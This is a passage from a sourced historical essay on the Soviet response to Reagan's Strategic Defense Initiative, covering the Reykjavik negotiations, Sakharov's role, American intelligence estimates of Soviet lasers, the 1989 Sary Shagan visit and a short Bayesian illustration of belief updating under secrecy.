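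Russia tested the glider again in February 2004 and presented it as an answer to the missile defenses the United States was planning. Development continued under the name Project 4202, and the resulting weapon, Avangard, entered service in December 2019. Avangard is launched on the SS-19, the Soviet missile that Naryad-V's designers had chosen to carry their interceptors. Topol-M and Avangard were both still in the Russian force in 2024.

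## How SDI entered and left the arms negotiations

Soviet diplomats tried to limit an American missile defense by treaty while Soviet designers looked for ways to defeat it. The diplomats argued that neither country could safely cut its missiles while the other was free to build a defense against those that remained. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev let a sweeping disarmament agreement fail over this point. Within three years his government had dropped the condition, although the United States had never accepted the limits he wanted.

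### The return to negotiations

Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks in November 1983 over the new American missiles in Europe. The following summer Moscow proposed talks on banning weapons in space. Washington accepted without preconditions but wanted to discuss offensive weapons too, and Moscow rejected that format. In November 1984 the two governments settled on parallel talks about space weapons, long-range ("strategic") weapons and intermediate-range missiles. Two months later they agreed that the goal was to stop the arms race on earth and prevent one in space.

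Some Americans credited SDI with bringing the Soviet Union back to arms negotiations. Podvig thinks it probably made returning harder. He argues that if Moscow's main goal had been to stop SDI, it should have offered something in exchange, yet its positions on both kinds of missiles had hardly changed since 1983. This is not conclusive, because a government can enter talks to stop a program and still offer nothing at the start. His better evidence is that internal Soviet estimates did not specifically cover SDI until about 1985, after Moscow had agreed to return.

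Soviet officials insisted on linking missile cuts to limits on defenses because of the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty, which long predated SDI. At a General Staff meeting in October 1984, someone suggested that the two countries delay any agreed missile cuts until they had also agreed on space weapons.

### Geneva, November 1985

By the time Reagan and Gorbachev first met, in Geneva, both had accepted the idea of cutting strategic weapons by half. Reagan proposed limiting each side to 6,000 warheads, with 4,500 on ballistic missiles and 1,500 on cruise missiles carried by aircraft. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985), Gorbachev asked what purpose such cuts would serve if the United States then put weapons in space.

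Gorbachev said he had asked a Soviet scientist why Reagan was so committed to SDI, and she had answered that the program would generate between $600 billion and $1 trillion in military spending. Reagan called this a fantasy and said the scientist reminded him of those who had told President Eisenhower that long-range missiles would never work. He said SDI was only an attempt to find out whether a defense was possible, and compared it to the gas masks countries had kept after agreeing not to use poison gas.

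Gorbachev asked, with some emotion, why Reagan would not believe that the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan replied that nobody could ask Americans to rely on his personal faith instead of a sound defense. Gorbachev had made the same argument in his letter that June, where he refused to judge American weapons by American assurances.

Reagan offered to let Soviet scientists visit American laboratories to see that SDI was not developing offensive weapons. Gorbachev would agree to open laboratories only if the two countries first banned space weapons. Visits would also have done little to settle the dispute, because Soviet officials feared what a laser could do as well as what its designers intended.

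### The offer to share the technology

Reagan answered Soviet suspicions mainly by promising to share any defense that worked. He repeated the promise several times in Geneva, and at Reykjavik he offered to put it in a treaty that would also eliminate ballistic missiles. He argued that if both countries had the same defense, neither could use it to gain an advantage.

Gorbachev pointed out in Geneva that the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. He was blunter at Reykjavik, according to the American notes of October 11 (National Security Archive, *Memorandum of Conversation*, 1986). He said he could not take Reagan's offer to share SDI seriously because the United States would not sell his country oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories. It would take "a second American Revolution," he said, before Washington handed over its most advanced inventions.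 Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not benefit. Gorbachev said he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

Reagan may well have meant his offer to share SDI, but he would leave office in January 1989, many years before anyone could have a working system. Roald Sagdeev, who had led the Committee of Soviet Scientists' work on missile defense, gave another reason for doubt in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roald Sagdeev* (1987). He thought Reagan might be sincere, but he had heard Americans with military experience call the plan unrealistic because SDI's technology was hard to separate from other military technology. Better sensors and computers, for example, would have improved many other Soviet weapons.

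Sagdeev thought it more important to ask whether two identical shields would be desirable at all. If his colleague Velikhov was right that two would be more dangerous than one, the offer would not have removed the danger even if a later president had honored it.

### Reykjavik and the word "laboratory"

Gorbachev came to Reykjavik with large concessions. He accepted a 50 percent cut in all types of strategic weapons, including the heavy SS-18 missiles that most worried the Americans. He also agreed to remove Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe without counting British and French nuclear forces, and to keep only 100 such warheads in Asia. But he offered these concessions as a package, and in return he wanted both countries to promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years and to keep work on space-based defenses in the laboratory.

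On the first afternoon, Gorbachev told Reagan that SDI was not at present "of military concern" to the Soviet Union, which would respond with different and cheaper means. He said he was worried about persuading his people and his allies to accept missile cuts while the Americans were destroying the ABM Treaty. The next morning he said the United States had made breakthroughs in one or two areas of SDI, but he did not name them. He also joked that some people thought he was encouraging the program to increase the American defense burden.

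By the last afternoon, October 12, the two sides' drafts differed in only a few places. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) contains the texts.

| Subject | Soviet draft | American draft |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
| Tests of space-based defenses | Only in laboratories | Whatever the treaty permits |
| First five years | Halve strategic offensive weapons | Halve strategic offensive weapons |
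| Second five years | Eliminate the other half | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
| After ten years | Negotiate what to do next | Either side may deploy defenses, unless they agree otherwise |

The American draft would have left both countries with nuclear-armed bombers and cruise missiles. When Gorbachev objected, Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev agreed, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." The two sides still had to settle the question of SDI tests.

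The two governments disagreed about what the ABM Treaty allowed. The Reagan administration favored a "broad" interpretation, under which it could test new kinds of space-based defenses outside the laboratory, so an American promise to do only what the treaty permitted did little to reassure Gorbachev. He offered to allow laboratory work on mockups and prototypes, but Reagan said that researchers eventually had to test their work outdoors.

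Reagan and Gorbachev each said he could not go home with the other's text. Reagan had promised Americans he would not give up SDI, and his conservative supporters were already "kicking his brains out". Gorbachev said people in Moscow would call him a fool if he cut his missiles while the Americans tested a defense in space. Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favor. Gorbachev replied that he would have understood a request to buy more American grain, but that this was a matter of principle.

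Reagan argued that a defense could threaten nobody once the missiles were gone, and his draft barred both sides from deploying one before then. This would have been a good answer if both countries had completed the cuts, but Gorbachev was more worried about the years while the cuts were under way. By the eighth or ninth year the Soviet Union would have had few missiles left, and the United States might have had a tested design and a strong temptation to break the agreement. Even a modest defense would have been dangerous to such a small force, just as it would be to the few missiles that survived a first strike.

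Yonas later wrote that Gorbachev ended the meeting with the words "It's laboratory or goodbye". The phrase appears in neither the American notes nor the Soviet ones (the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, 1986), but it is a fair summary. In both, Gorbachev says that without the laboratory limit they might as well part and forget what they had discussed.

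Limiting SDI to the laboratory might not have hindered it very much. Yonas believes its scientists had enough laboratory work for ten years and that the word "laboratory" left plenty of room for interpretation. Before the summit, Shultz had advised Reagan to give the Soviets "the sleeves from our vest" and let them think they had won the overcoat. But the Soviet text would probably have ruled out experiments like the collision of two rocket stages in orbit earlier that year, and Reagan thought agreeing to the word would look like surrender.

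Yonas also suspects that Gorbachev wanted the limit mainly to restrain his own defense industry, which was preparing to launch Skif-DM, the mock-up of an orbiting laser station. Neither set of notes supports this conjecture. Podvig argues more modestly, from the Soviet documents, that the political leaders could not resist the industry's pressure to match SDI and were not confident they could control what it built, so a limit on American work would have helped them at home too. The limit would have restricted real Soviet plans, since weapons experiments were planned for Skif-DM until officials canceled them four months later.

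### Sakharov and the untying of the package

Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped create the Soviet hydrogen bomb, returned to Moscow in December 1986 after nearly seven years of internal exile for his political activity. At an international disarmament forum in February, he attacked both SDI and his own government's insistence on a package deal. In *Of Arms and Reforms*, the text of his speeches that he gave to *Time*, he called SDI a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that German forces bypassed in 1940.

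Earlier critics had already made most of his technical points, but he also rejected the argument that a partial defense would be useful after an American first strike. He said that Soviet retaliation would not necessarily be much weaker than a full attack, and that almost everything that defeated the defense in a full attack would also defeat it in a retaliatory one. This argument is only partly convincing, because some Soviet anti-satellite weapons were too slow to clear a path once an attack had begun.

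His case against the package was more original. He argued that if Moscow kept the package, there would be no cuts, the arms race would continue and the United States would deploy SDI anyway. If Moscow dropped it, both countries could reduce their missiles, and SDI would probably lose support in Congress. In the worst case, the United States would deploy SDI after the cuts had begun. Moscow could then stop cutting and build mobile missiles and anti-satellite weapons, at about the same cost as continuing the arms race. Dropping the package would therefore leave the Soviet Union no worse off than keeping it, and probably better off.

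Sakharov's argument depends on having enough time to reverse the cuts. That was reasonable to assume because the United States would have needed years to launch hundreds of stations, and everyone would have seen them. But Velikhov and Andrei Kokoshin, who had helped lead the public criticism of SDI, argued at length against some of Sakharov's ideas at the forum. *Pravda* reported Sakharov's criticism of SDI but left out his criticism of the package.

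The Politburo discussed the question on February 26, ten days after the forum ended. The meeting notes, the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), show that Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, was the first to suggest taking the intermediate-range SS-20 missiles out of the package. Yegor Ligachev, another senior member, pressed for an immediate agreement on them. Gorbachev liked the idea of a dramatic offer but at first resisted part of it, saying, "We need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI." By the end of the meeting he had decided to take the missiles out of the package, and he announced this two days later.

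The members mostly talked about public opinion. The Soviet Union had just resumed nuclear tests after a long moratorium, and Gorbachev wanted to soften the reaction in Western Europe. Nobody in the notes mentions Sakharov or countermeasures, or says that SDI would fail. Gorbachev complained that the Americans were using the talks to gain time for SDI.

The decision was also a smaller change than it seemed, and it did not require Gorbachev to change his mind about SDI. He had told Reagan in Geneva that he was willing to sign a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles, but then tied them to SDI again at Reykjavik. Gromyko himself called his proposal a step backward. The SS-20s could not reach the United States from their bases, so giving them up did not weaken Soviet retaliation against American territory. In exchange, the Americans would remove the Pershings that Moscow feared.

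### From Washington to Wyoming

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in Washington in December 1987. When Reagan said the United States intended to deploy SDI, Gorbachev answered, "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work." He told Reagan to go ahead if that was what he wanted. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union effectively dropped the issue at this summit, which he misdates to September.

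Westwick disagrees. He notes that Soviet scientists tested an X-ray laser in late 1987, and that Soviet negotiators continued to link SDI to the START talks on strategic weapons. In October 1987 Marshal Akhromeyev told the *New York Times* that the United States could in theory build an effective shield if it had only 6,000 Soviet warheads to stop.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if Moscow had stopped demanding immediate limits but still hoped for some later. The CIA's *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI*, written just before the summit, describes this approach. A Soviet negotiator had said on November 10 that his government wanted a promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and would leave disputes about the treaty's meaning to a joint commission. The CIA predicted that Moscow would still insist on clear limits before it signed a START treaty. A footnote recorded a dissenting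 view that Moscow would not need to insist, because opposition to SDI in Congress was so strong.

The dissenters proved right about the outcome. In 1989, before a meeting of foreign ministers in Wyoming, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed to separate START from SDI. According to Westwick, he acted without the approval of the five agency heads who usually settled Soviet positions on arms control. They included the defense minister and the heads of the KGB and the Military Industrial Commission, whose agencies had done the most to shape the Soviet response to SDI.

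### Why the Soviet position changed

The simplest explanation, offered by Sakharov's supporters, is that he changed the policy. Von Hippel (2017) writes that the Soviet leadership endorsed Sakharov's view two weeks after he expressed it, which opened the way to deep cuts in nuclear forces. But Sakharov had asked for much more than he got. He also wanted to drop the package for intercontinental missiles, and he was still asking for this after the Politburo had acted, according to The New York Review of Books. Westwick doubts that a man just back from exile, who had left weapons work in 1968, could have changed national policy so quickly.

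Contrary to Westwick's claim, Sakharov did address the fear of offensive weapons in space. He told the forum that missiles based in orbit would carry much lighter warheads than ground-based missiles of similar cost, and that lasers able to start fires from 100 kilometers away would have to be extremely powerful and would not be very reliable. Sakharov may have made it easier to defend a decision that the Politburo had other reasons to make. The same is probably true of other scientists, because Moscow had kept the package even though they had been saying since 1983 that SDI would not work.

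Podvig gives more weight to the countermeasures. In his account, detailed and affordable plans such as Protivodeystviye gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue missile cuts without limits on SDI. This fits Gorbachev's relaxed manner in Washington, but it can't explain the decision of February 1987, because the military and the industry did not present the plans until July. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had told Reagan about a cheaper Soviet response the day before he refused to sign without the laboratory limit. A general belief that countermeasures would work was therefore not enough to make him drop that demand. Specific plans may have persuaded him, though the Soviet retreat on START came two years after the government approved them.

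Westwick emphasizes Gorbachev's growing power over the military and the defense industry. Gorbachev removed much of the Defense Ministry's leadership in 1987 and reshaped the Politburo in September 1988. His growing power could explain how Shevardnadze bypassed the usual agencies in 1989. It explains much less about February 1987, when two conservatives, Gromyko and Ligachev, argued for untying the package. Nine months later the CIA listed both men among the chief skeptics of Gorbachev's arms control policies.

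By 1989 the American program was also less frightening. Congress had cut its budget, and its managers had accepted that beam weapons were far from ready. They were turning to Brilliant Pebbles, small interceptors that could not attack targets on the ground. The CIA reported that in the spring of 1987 a Soviet diplomat had already called SDI an "empty issue" and predicted that Congress would stop any part of it that threatened the ABM Treaty. The program's decline is therefore a good explanation for the Soviet shift in 1989, but no published document shows how much it mattered to Shevardnadze compared with his new freedom to act.

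### Did SDI help end the Cold War?

Some argue that SDI threatened the Soviet Union with a competition in advanced technology that its economy could not sustain. In this view, Soviet leaders had to choose between falling behind and making concessions, and the pressure strengthened the case for reform. The historian John Lewis Gaddis suggested that SDI may have been highly effective in promoting reform inside the Soviet Union.

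Gorbachev's words give this argument some support. Before Reykjavik he said that his country would lose a new arms race, and he then offered cuts that no previous Soviet leader had offered. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, had called SDI the "quintessential" bargaining chip in 1984, and at Reykjavik Gorbachev showed how much he would concede to limit it. The concessions continued after he separated a deal on intermediate-range missiles from the dispute over SDI. In 1987 the Soviet Union even agreed to destroy its new Oka missiles, according to the History News Network.

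Podvig reads the same events as evidence that SDI delayed disarmament. Gorbachev wanted large cuts for reasons other than SDI, and the program stood in the way. Podvig found no sign that Soviet officials considered trading strategic forces for limits on SDI, and he thinks they were prepared to postpone the cuts until Washington changed its position. He also argues that SDI strengthened the Soviet officials who benefited from confrontation. Sakharov had made part of this case at the forum, saying that SDI was impeding negotiations and that trying to exhaust the Soviet Union would stop its democratization.

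Podvig's claim about trading is hard to reconcile with Reykjavik, where Gorbachev tied deep cuts in strategic missiles to the laboratory limit on SDI. Podvig would answer that Gorbachev wanted the cuts anyway and needed the limit to make them safe. The notes of the meeting fit both interpretations, but they do show that Reagan refused the limit in 1986. The United States never used SDI as a bargaining chip, because the treaties came after Moscow had stopped trying to negotiate limits on it.

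It is also uncertain how much was lost at Reykjavik, because SDI may have prevented an agreement that neither government could have carried out. If Reagan had accepted the word "laboratory", he and Gorbachev would have agreed in principle to abolish nuclear weapons within ten years. Yonas thinks the agreement would have met enormous resistance in both countries, and Senator Sam Nunn, a leading American expert on arms control, said it would have been a painfully embarrassing display of American ineptitude.

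The Soviet documents are strongest on weapons programs and formal negotiating positions. They count against the claims that SDI brought Moscow back to the talks or that building weapons in response to it bankrupted the country. They are much less informative about Gorbachev's motives, because most of Podvig's evidence comes from Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the Central Committee's defense department, and the Politburo notes record only what people said at meetings. Gorbachev might have pushed harder for reform at home because he feared a future arms race, without giving SDI as the reason. He later credited his own reforms and "new thinking" with ending the Cold War, but he had good reason to prefer that explanation.

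## How American intelligence judged Soviet fears and Soviet beam weapons

American analysts had to explain Soviet behavior as it happened, without the Politburo notes and ministry papers that historians now use. They could photograph test sites from space and read Soviet newspapers, but they knew little about what Soviet leaders said to one another or how well Soviet weapons worked.

### Forecasting the Soviet response

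The intelligence agencies finished their first joint forecast, the CIA's *Possible Soviet Responses to the U.S. Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), six months after Reagan's speech. They predicted that deploying new advanced systems on top of Moscow's planned modernization would put "substantial additional pressures on the Soviet economy". Allen Thomson, a CIA weapons analyst who helped draft the assessment, said in an online discussion, Thomson (2000), *Re: NMD test fails!*, that he had written those lines as placeholders, though he had no expertise in economics. He said he asked the economic analysts for something better, but none of them would commit to a forecast, so his placeholders became the agreed view of the intelligence community.

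The prediction was never tested, because the Soviet Union did not deploy such systems. The drafters also described what the Soviets would be able to do "from 2005 onward". Thomson recalled that anyone who had given the Soviet Union even a tiny chance of collapse would have been "branded a kook". In February 1983 the agencies had agreed without dissent that economic trouble would not significantly affect Soviet strategic forces, because those forces had high priority. By 1990 Soviet weapons projects were running out of money.

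At RAND, Benjamin Lambeth and Kevin Lewis relied mostly on Soviet public statements, military doctrine and known weapons programs. Lambeth (1986), in *The Soviet Union and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, expected Moscow to try to stop SDI by political means before committing to expensive programs. He took the size of the Soviet campaign as "powerful evidence" that Moscow feared SDI would work too well. He declined to forecast the technical response because that would have meant guessing both Soviet intentions and the future of SDI. Lewis's companion study, *Possible Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1986), reported general agreement that Moscow would try to stop, circumvent, emulate and neutralize the American program. The Soviet Union did attempt or plan all four, but the list was broad enough to fit almost any response.

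In their final report, in January 1988, Lambeth and Lewis saw little evidence that Moscow felt it needed a crash effort. They estimated that the Soviet Union would have to spend the equivalent of about $12 billion over two decades to keep its missiles effective against space-based interceptors, and perhaps ten times as much or more to copy SDI. The archives also indicate that there was no crash effort and that countermeasures were relatively cheap.

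They were less accurate about how Moscow would make its decisions. The industrial ministries had shaped the Soviet response around their own projects, but both men expected the General Staff to impose a "reasonably coherent and disciplined" response, with some influence from the services that had most at stake. The leadership had approved the ministries' plan eleven months before Lambeth wrote, in June 1986, that the Kremlin was almost surely debating its responses.

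The CIA analysts studying Soviet resources in November 1987 had both secret and public sources. One person, whose identity is redacted in the released text, had received six times as much money for SDI-related research as in 1984. The analysts still found no major new weapons purchases. They expected the key decisions to come between 1988 and 1990, and thought that weapons developed from scratch after that would not enter production until after 2000.

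They also estimated the cost of several possible Soviet responses. Building enough long-range missiles to overwhelm a defense would cost about 73 billion rubles over ten years, twice what they expected the Soviet Union to spend on those missiles otherwise. Going around the defense with up to 320 bombers and 7,700 cruise missiles would cost about 33 billion. A small mixture of measures would hardly affect the economy, but they concluded that Soviet claims of a quick and cheap answer probably understated the difficulty of anything larger.

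The analysts said that these were illustrations, not predictions, and that they lacked the data to estimate total Soviet spending on missile-defense research. Their forecast has held up best of the four. Podvig's documents support it, although the countermeasures that Soviet leaders approved that July would have cost much less than the large deployments whose cost the CIA estimated.

That month, the same CIA office also wrote a paper on the Soviet negotiating position. Its analysts saw no prospect that Soviet leaders would stop regarding large offensive forces as essential insurance against an American defense, so they expected Moscow to keep tying missile cuts to limits on SDI. This expectation proved wrong in 1989, when Shevardnadze dropped the condition.

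The evidence for the prediction was good but limited. Besides Marshal Akhromeyev's public statements, the analysts had a classified Soviet military publication in which General M. M. Kozlov wrote that SDI was meant to give the United States an advantage. Soviet negotiators had also said they feared that the Americans would deploy a defense before testing was complete. In early 1985 they cited the atomic bombs of 1945, which they said the Americans had used while the weapons were still prototypes.

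The analysts inferred from such statements that there was a "strong consensus" among the Politburo and the military. They were probably right about the consensus in 1987, but they did not foresee that Shevardnadze would bypass the officials who held it. The CIA had misjudged Gorbachev's circle before. In June 1985 its director, William Casey, told Reagan that Gorbachev and the people around him were "not reformers and liberalizers".

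### Would Moscow break out of the ABM Treaty?

American officials also worried that the Soviet Union would build its own national missile defense. In October 1982 the intelligence agencies put the chance at "about 10 to 30 percent" that Moscow would abandon the ABM Treaty and deploy one during the 1980s. They reasoned in the CIA's *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense* (1982) that Moscow benefited from the treaty and would not want to provoke a large American buildup.

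The agencies disagreed openly. Army intelligence put the chance at 10 percent or less. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the others might have understated the danger, while the State Department's analysts doubted that the Soviet Union could deploy a significant defense before 1990. All acknowledged major uncertainty about how well such a defense would work.

The president's January 1984 directive founding SDI described this possibility in more urgent terms. In *Mutually Assured Misperception on SDI*, Hoffman quotes a passage from it, long kept secret, about "growing concern over a potential Soviet breakout". He considers the concern exaggerated, and events support his view. The concern had some basis, though, because Soviet engineers were working on defenses for major administrative centers and military sites outside Moscow, as well as on movable equipment.

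The strongest American evidence was a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outward, but this one was about 750 kilometers from the nearest border and pointed across Soviet territory. American officials said it violated the treaty and could help direct a national defense, while the Soviets said it tracked objects in space. According to Hoffman, it was an early-warning radar that the Soviets had put inland to save money. The Americans were therefore right that it violated the treaty but had mistaken its purpose, and the false Soviet explanation made their suspicion more reasonable.

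### Publicizing Soviet lasers

The administration wanted Americans to know about Soviet work on missile defense, because that work made SDI look like a response. Lawrence Gershwin, the national intelligence officer for strategic weapons, told the CIA's leaders in October 1986 that the effort to publicize it had been "a general failure". In *Unclassified Statement on Soviet Strategic Defense*, Gershwin (1986) blamed the White House for neglecting good material and said the Pentagon lacked credibility. He suggested that he and Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, might brief Congress in public, but warned that critics might accuse them, unfairly in his view, of politicizing intelligence by choosing what to release.

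The material he recommended included a pamphlet that the Defense and State Departments had published in October 1985. It stated that more than 10,000 Soviet scientists and engineers were working on lasers at over half a dozen major sites. A program of that size would cost an estimated $1 billion a year at American prices, a figure that indicated how much work was going on but not how powerful the lasers were.

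Gates gave a speech on the subject in California in November 1986 and a revised version to a military intelligence association in January 1987. He repeated the $1 billion figure without explaining that it was an American price. He also said the Soviet Union had spent nearly $150 billion on strategic defense in ten years, almost 15 times as much as the United States. Much of that gap came from bomber defenses, which the United States had largely dismantled in the 1960s. However, Gates warned his audience not to rely on the absolute figures.

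His forecasts for beam weapons were more cautious than those in the pamphlet.

| Possible Soviet weapon | Pamphlet, October 1985 | Gates, January 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype space laser for attacking satellites | By the end of the 1980s | By the early 1990s |
| Ground-based laser against missiles | Prototypes by the late 1980s | Feasibility tests by the late 1980s |
| Tests of parts for a large ground-based system | Early 1990s | 1990s |
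| Working ground-based laser defense | Late 1990s or after 2000 | After 2000 |
| Working space-based laser defense | Possibly after 2000 | Possibly after 2000 |

Several of the predicted dates had moved later in fifteen months, and even the later ones proved too early. Work on the Soviet orbiting laser, Skif, stopped in 1987 before engineers had a suitable laser for it. But the analysts were right that the Soviet Union wanted such a weapon, and they did not expect a working laser defense much earlier than Velikhov's commission had expected prototypes. Reagan went further than the pamphlet in a radio address that October, saying the Soviets might have an advanced system in space by the end of the century.

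Gates began his January speech, in the CIA text, by saying that Gorbachev believed "nearly as strongly as Ronald Reagan that SDI will work". He inferred this partly from the Soviet campaign against SDI and partly from Soviet work on similar weapons. Neither is good evidence, since a government may campaign against a program that it only fears might work, and may do research to find out whether it could work. Velikhov had told Gorbachev that he did not expect SDI to work before the end of the century. Ten months before the speech, Gorbachev had asked his advisers whether they should be less afraid of it.

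Velikhov had signed a newspaper advertisement saying that SDI would fail. Gates also tried to discredit him by pointing out that he had made his early reputation in beam-weapon research, but that experience could just as easily have given Velikhov good reasons for doubt.

### The visit to Sary Shagan

The 1985 pamphlet contained a drawing of a test site at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, with a laser beam rising from one of its buildings. According to the caption, the site had lasers "that could be used in an antisatellite role today" and possibly against missiles later. The text was more tentative, describing a laser that "may be capable" of damaging some satellite components.

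Velikhov wanted to answer such claims by inviting foreigners to see the site, and he suggested that Gorbachev announce the invitation at the Moscow forum of February 1987. Officials who opposed him objected in an internal paper, *Reference Note on the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*, that the equipment dated from the early 1970s and that one set of lasers looked "like a museum item". They expected visitors to conclude either that Soviet technology was extremely backward or that their hosts were hiding something better. They also found it "absolutely unclear" why the country should prove that it had no lasers able to counter SDI.

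Velikhov got his way two years later, on July 8, 1989, when he took ten Americans to the site, including three congressmen, two newspaper reporters and the physicist Frank von Hippel. The fact sheets by Cochran, Paine and von Hippel (1989), *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym*, describe two laser systems that shared one set of aiming mirrors. The first consisted of 19 small ruby lasers with a combined average power of about 100 watts. The second was a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser, but only 1 or 2 kilowatts reached the mirrors. The mirrors had no cooling, and operators fed the computer punch cards.

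The engineers said they used the lasers to track aircraft up to 60 or 70 kilometers away, which carried special reflectors to make tracking easier. They had also tried to track a satellite fitted with a reflector, most recently in August 1988, but could not follow it continuously.

Von Hippel had expected something like the 2-megawatt American laser in New Mexico. In a report printed with Velikhov's article *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, he calculated that even a perfect 20-kilowatt beam would be much weaker than sunlight at a satellite. Leaving a 30-centimeter mirror, the beam would be about 26 meters wide at an altitude of 300 kilometers and would deliver an average of about 40 watts per square meter, or 3 percent of the strength of sunlight. That is too weak to burn a satellite, but it does not rule out dazzling a sensitive instrument pointed straight at the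 beam.

The Pentagon did not change its estimate. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989), a spokesman said that the visitors' videotape "just confirms what we have been saying for four years" and maintained that the lasers could significantly damage a satellite. He gave no technical reason. The Pentagon was then asking for $94.5 million for anti-satellite work, which it justified by citing Soviet capabilities. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, argued more convincingly that a brief visit to one part of a large complex could not show that the whole was harmless.

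The visit lasted about three hours, and none of the Americans was a laser expert. CIA analysts later told them that there might be another laser laboratory at Sary Shagan. The Soviet officials' internal paper supports some of the analysts' caution. It lists an air-defense laser weapon called Omega-2M at the test range, and a more advanced anti-satellite system that engineers planned to have there in experimental form by 1991. It also describes the carbon dioxide laser as part of a mock-up for aiming space-defense weapons, whereas the hosts had told the visitors that the site was for laser radar research. American intelligence had therefore been right that the building had a military purpose, but its lasers were far too weak for the role in the pamphlet's caption.

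### Buildings, budgets and secrecy

About a kilometer from the lasers, the visitors saw an empty underground room about 70 meters long, with heavy walls and blast doors. Soviet engineers had built it around 1970 for a high-powered laser driven by explosives, then abandoned the project. A satellite could photograph the blast wall above the room but could not show that the room was empty. Nobody has published the evidence behind the American estimate, but structures like this may help explain the estimate.

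Analysts could also learn little from buildings about the projects a government had rejected. In his 1989 article, Velikhov recalled that around 1980 the rocket designer Vladimir Chelomey had gone directly to Brezhnev with a proposal for a space-based defense using interceptors, and that a commission under a deputy defense minister had turned it down. Gates, who told his audience about Soviet research on similar weapons, did not mention this decision. Velikhov's account was also incomplete. He wrote that the government had stopped its beam-weapon program around 1972, but Terra-3 continued until 1978 and work on Skif began in 1976.

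Soviet intelligence, by contrast, had more information about the United States than it could interpret. In early 1985 the KGB told its officers to find out SDI's targets, dates and budget, and whether the program was a "large-scale disinformation operation". According to Hoffman, Vitalii Kataev's office at the Central Committee received about ten cables a day on political, military and technical subjects, and 30 to 40 percent of them dealt with missile defense. Many of the intelligence reports were press clippings. Kataev thought Soviet analysts were more afraid of underestimating the threat than of overestimating it. Nobody could prove that SDI would fail, so the analysts reported that it might succeed.

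American estimators had reasoned similarly in 1982, when they wrote that "even a low probability" of an effective Soviet defense was cause for concern. That is sensible military planning as long as the officials who use the estimate remember that the probability was low.

Soviet specialists also wondered why practical Americans would spend so much on a shield that Velikhov said could not work. Some suspected a bluff. A few decided SDI was a cover for rescuing American arms companies from bankruptcy and developing new military technology. Hoffman thinks this group assumed that arms makers had as much power in Washington as they did in Moscow. Gates made a similar leap when he took the Soviet Union's own research as a sign that it believed in SDI.

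In December 1989, five months after the visit to Sary Shagan, ten Soviet scientists and arms negotiators toured a laser site in California that the American company TRW ran for SDI. Reagan had offered this kind of visit at Geneva. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Visit TRW Lab for Precedent-Setting Briefing on SDI Work* (1989) reported that American officials hoped the tour would lead to regular visits between the two countries' laboratories.

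## Did belief or observed progress drive the Soviet response?

Soviet leaders approved their largest response to SDI in July 1985, when the program was eighteen months old and the most impressive American result was one interceptor hitting one dummy warhead. Inferring from this lack of progress that they acted on belief requires two assumptions: that they would have spent money on a response only if they thought SDI would probably work, and that a lack of results would have changed their minds. Two small calculations show why neither assumption is safe. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates of what anyone in Moscow thought.

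### Updating: why silence changes few minds

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that American scientists have made a breakthrough that would make missile defense work. The Americans would keep it secret, and the analyst's sources would have an 80 percent chance of missing it. A year passes, and the sources report nothing.

In 100 such cases, 20 would contain a breakthrough, and 16 of those would stay hidden. The analyst would see nothing in those 16 cases and in the 80 without a breakthrough, or 96 in all. Seeing nothing therefore lowers the chance of a breakthrough from 20 percent to 16/96, or about 17 percent. In general, if *p* is the starting belief and *h* is the chance that a breakthrough stays hidden, the belief after seeing nothing is *ph* / (*ph* + 1 − *p*).

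| Starting belief | After silence, if 80% of successes stay hidden | If 50% stay hidden | If 10% stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 17% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |

Secrecy preserves beliefs because the analyst expected to see nothing either way. A skeptic who starts at 5 percent and a believer who starts at 50 percent still disagree after a year of silence, and neither has made a mistake. Five years of silence would lower a 20 percent belief to about 8 percent if each year gave a new chance of discovery. In practice, the rules that hid a result in the first year would probably still hide it in the fifth, so the belief would fall more slowly.

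A distant deadline, much like secrecy, makes it hard to tell whether a program is on course. Velikhov's commission expected no prototype beam weapons before about 2000, so a program would have had little to show in 1987 whether it was going to succeed by then or fail.

Successful component tests are weaker evidence that a complete defense is possible than they seem. If a hit like the Army's in 1984 were 90 percent likely when such a defense is possible and 60 percent likely when it is not, seeing one would raise the probability an analyst gives to such a defense being possible from 20 percent to only 27 percent.

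The figure of 80 percent is too high for much of SDI. The Americans published their budgets and many of their doubts, and they could not have launched hundreds of battle stations unnoticed. Because of secrecy, the Soviets could go on believing in a laboratory breakthrough, such as the X-ray laser, but they could hardly go on believing that a working shield was about to appear. American openness could also make prediction harder. Hoffman quotes a 1983 remark by the Harvard Nuclear Study Group that the Soviets had too much information to predict American behavior, while Americans had too little to predict Soviet behavior.

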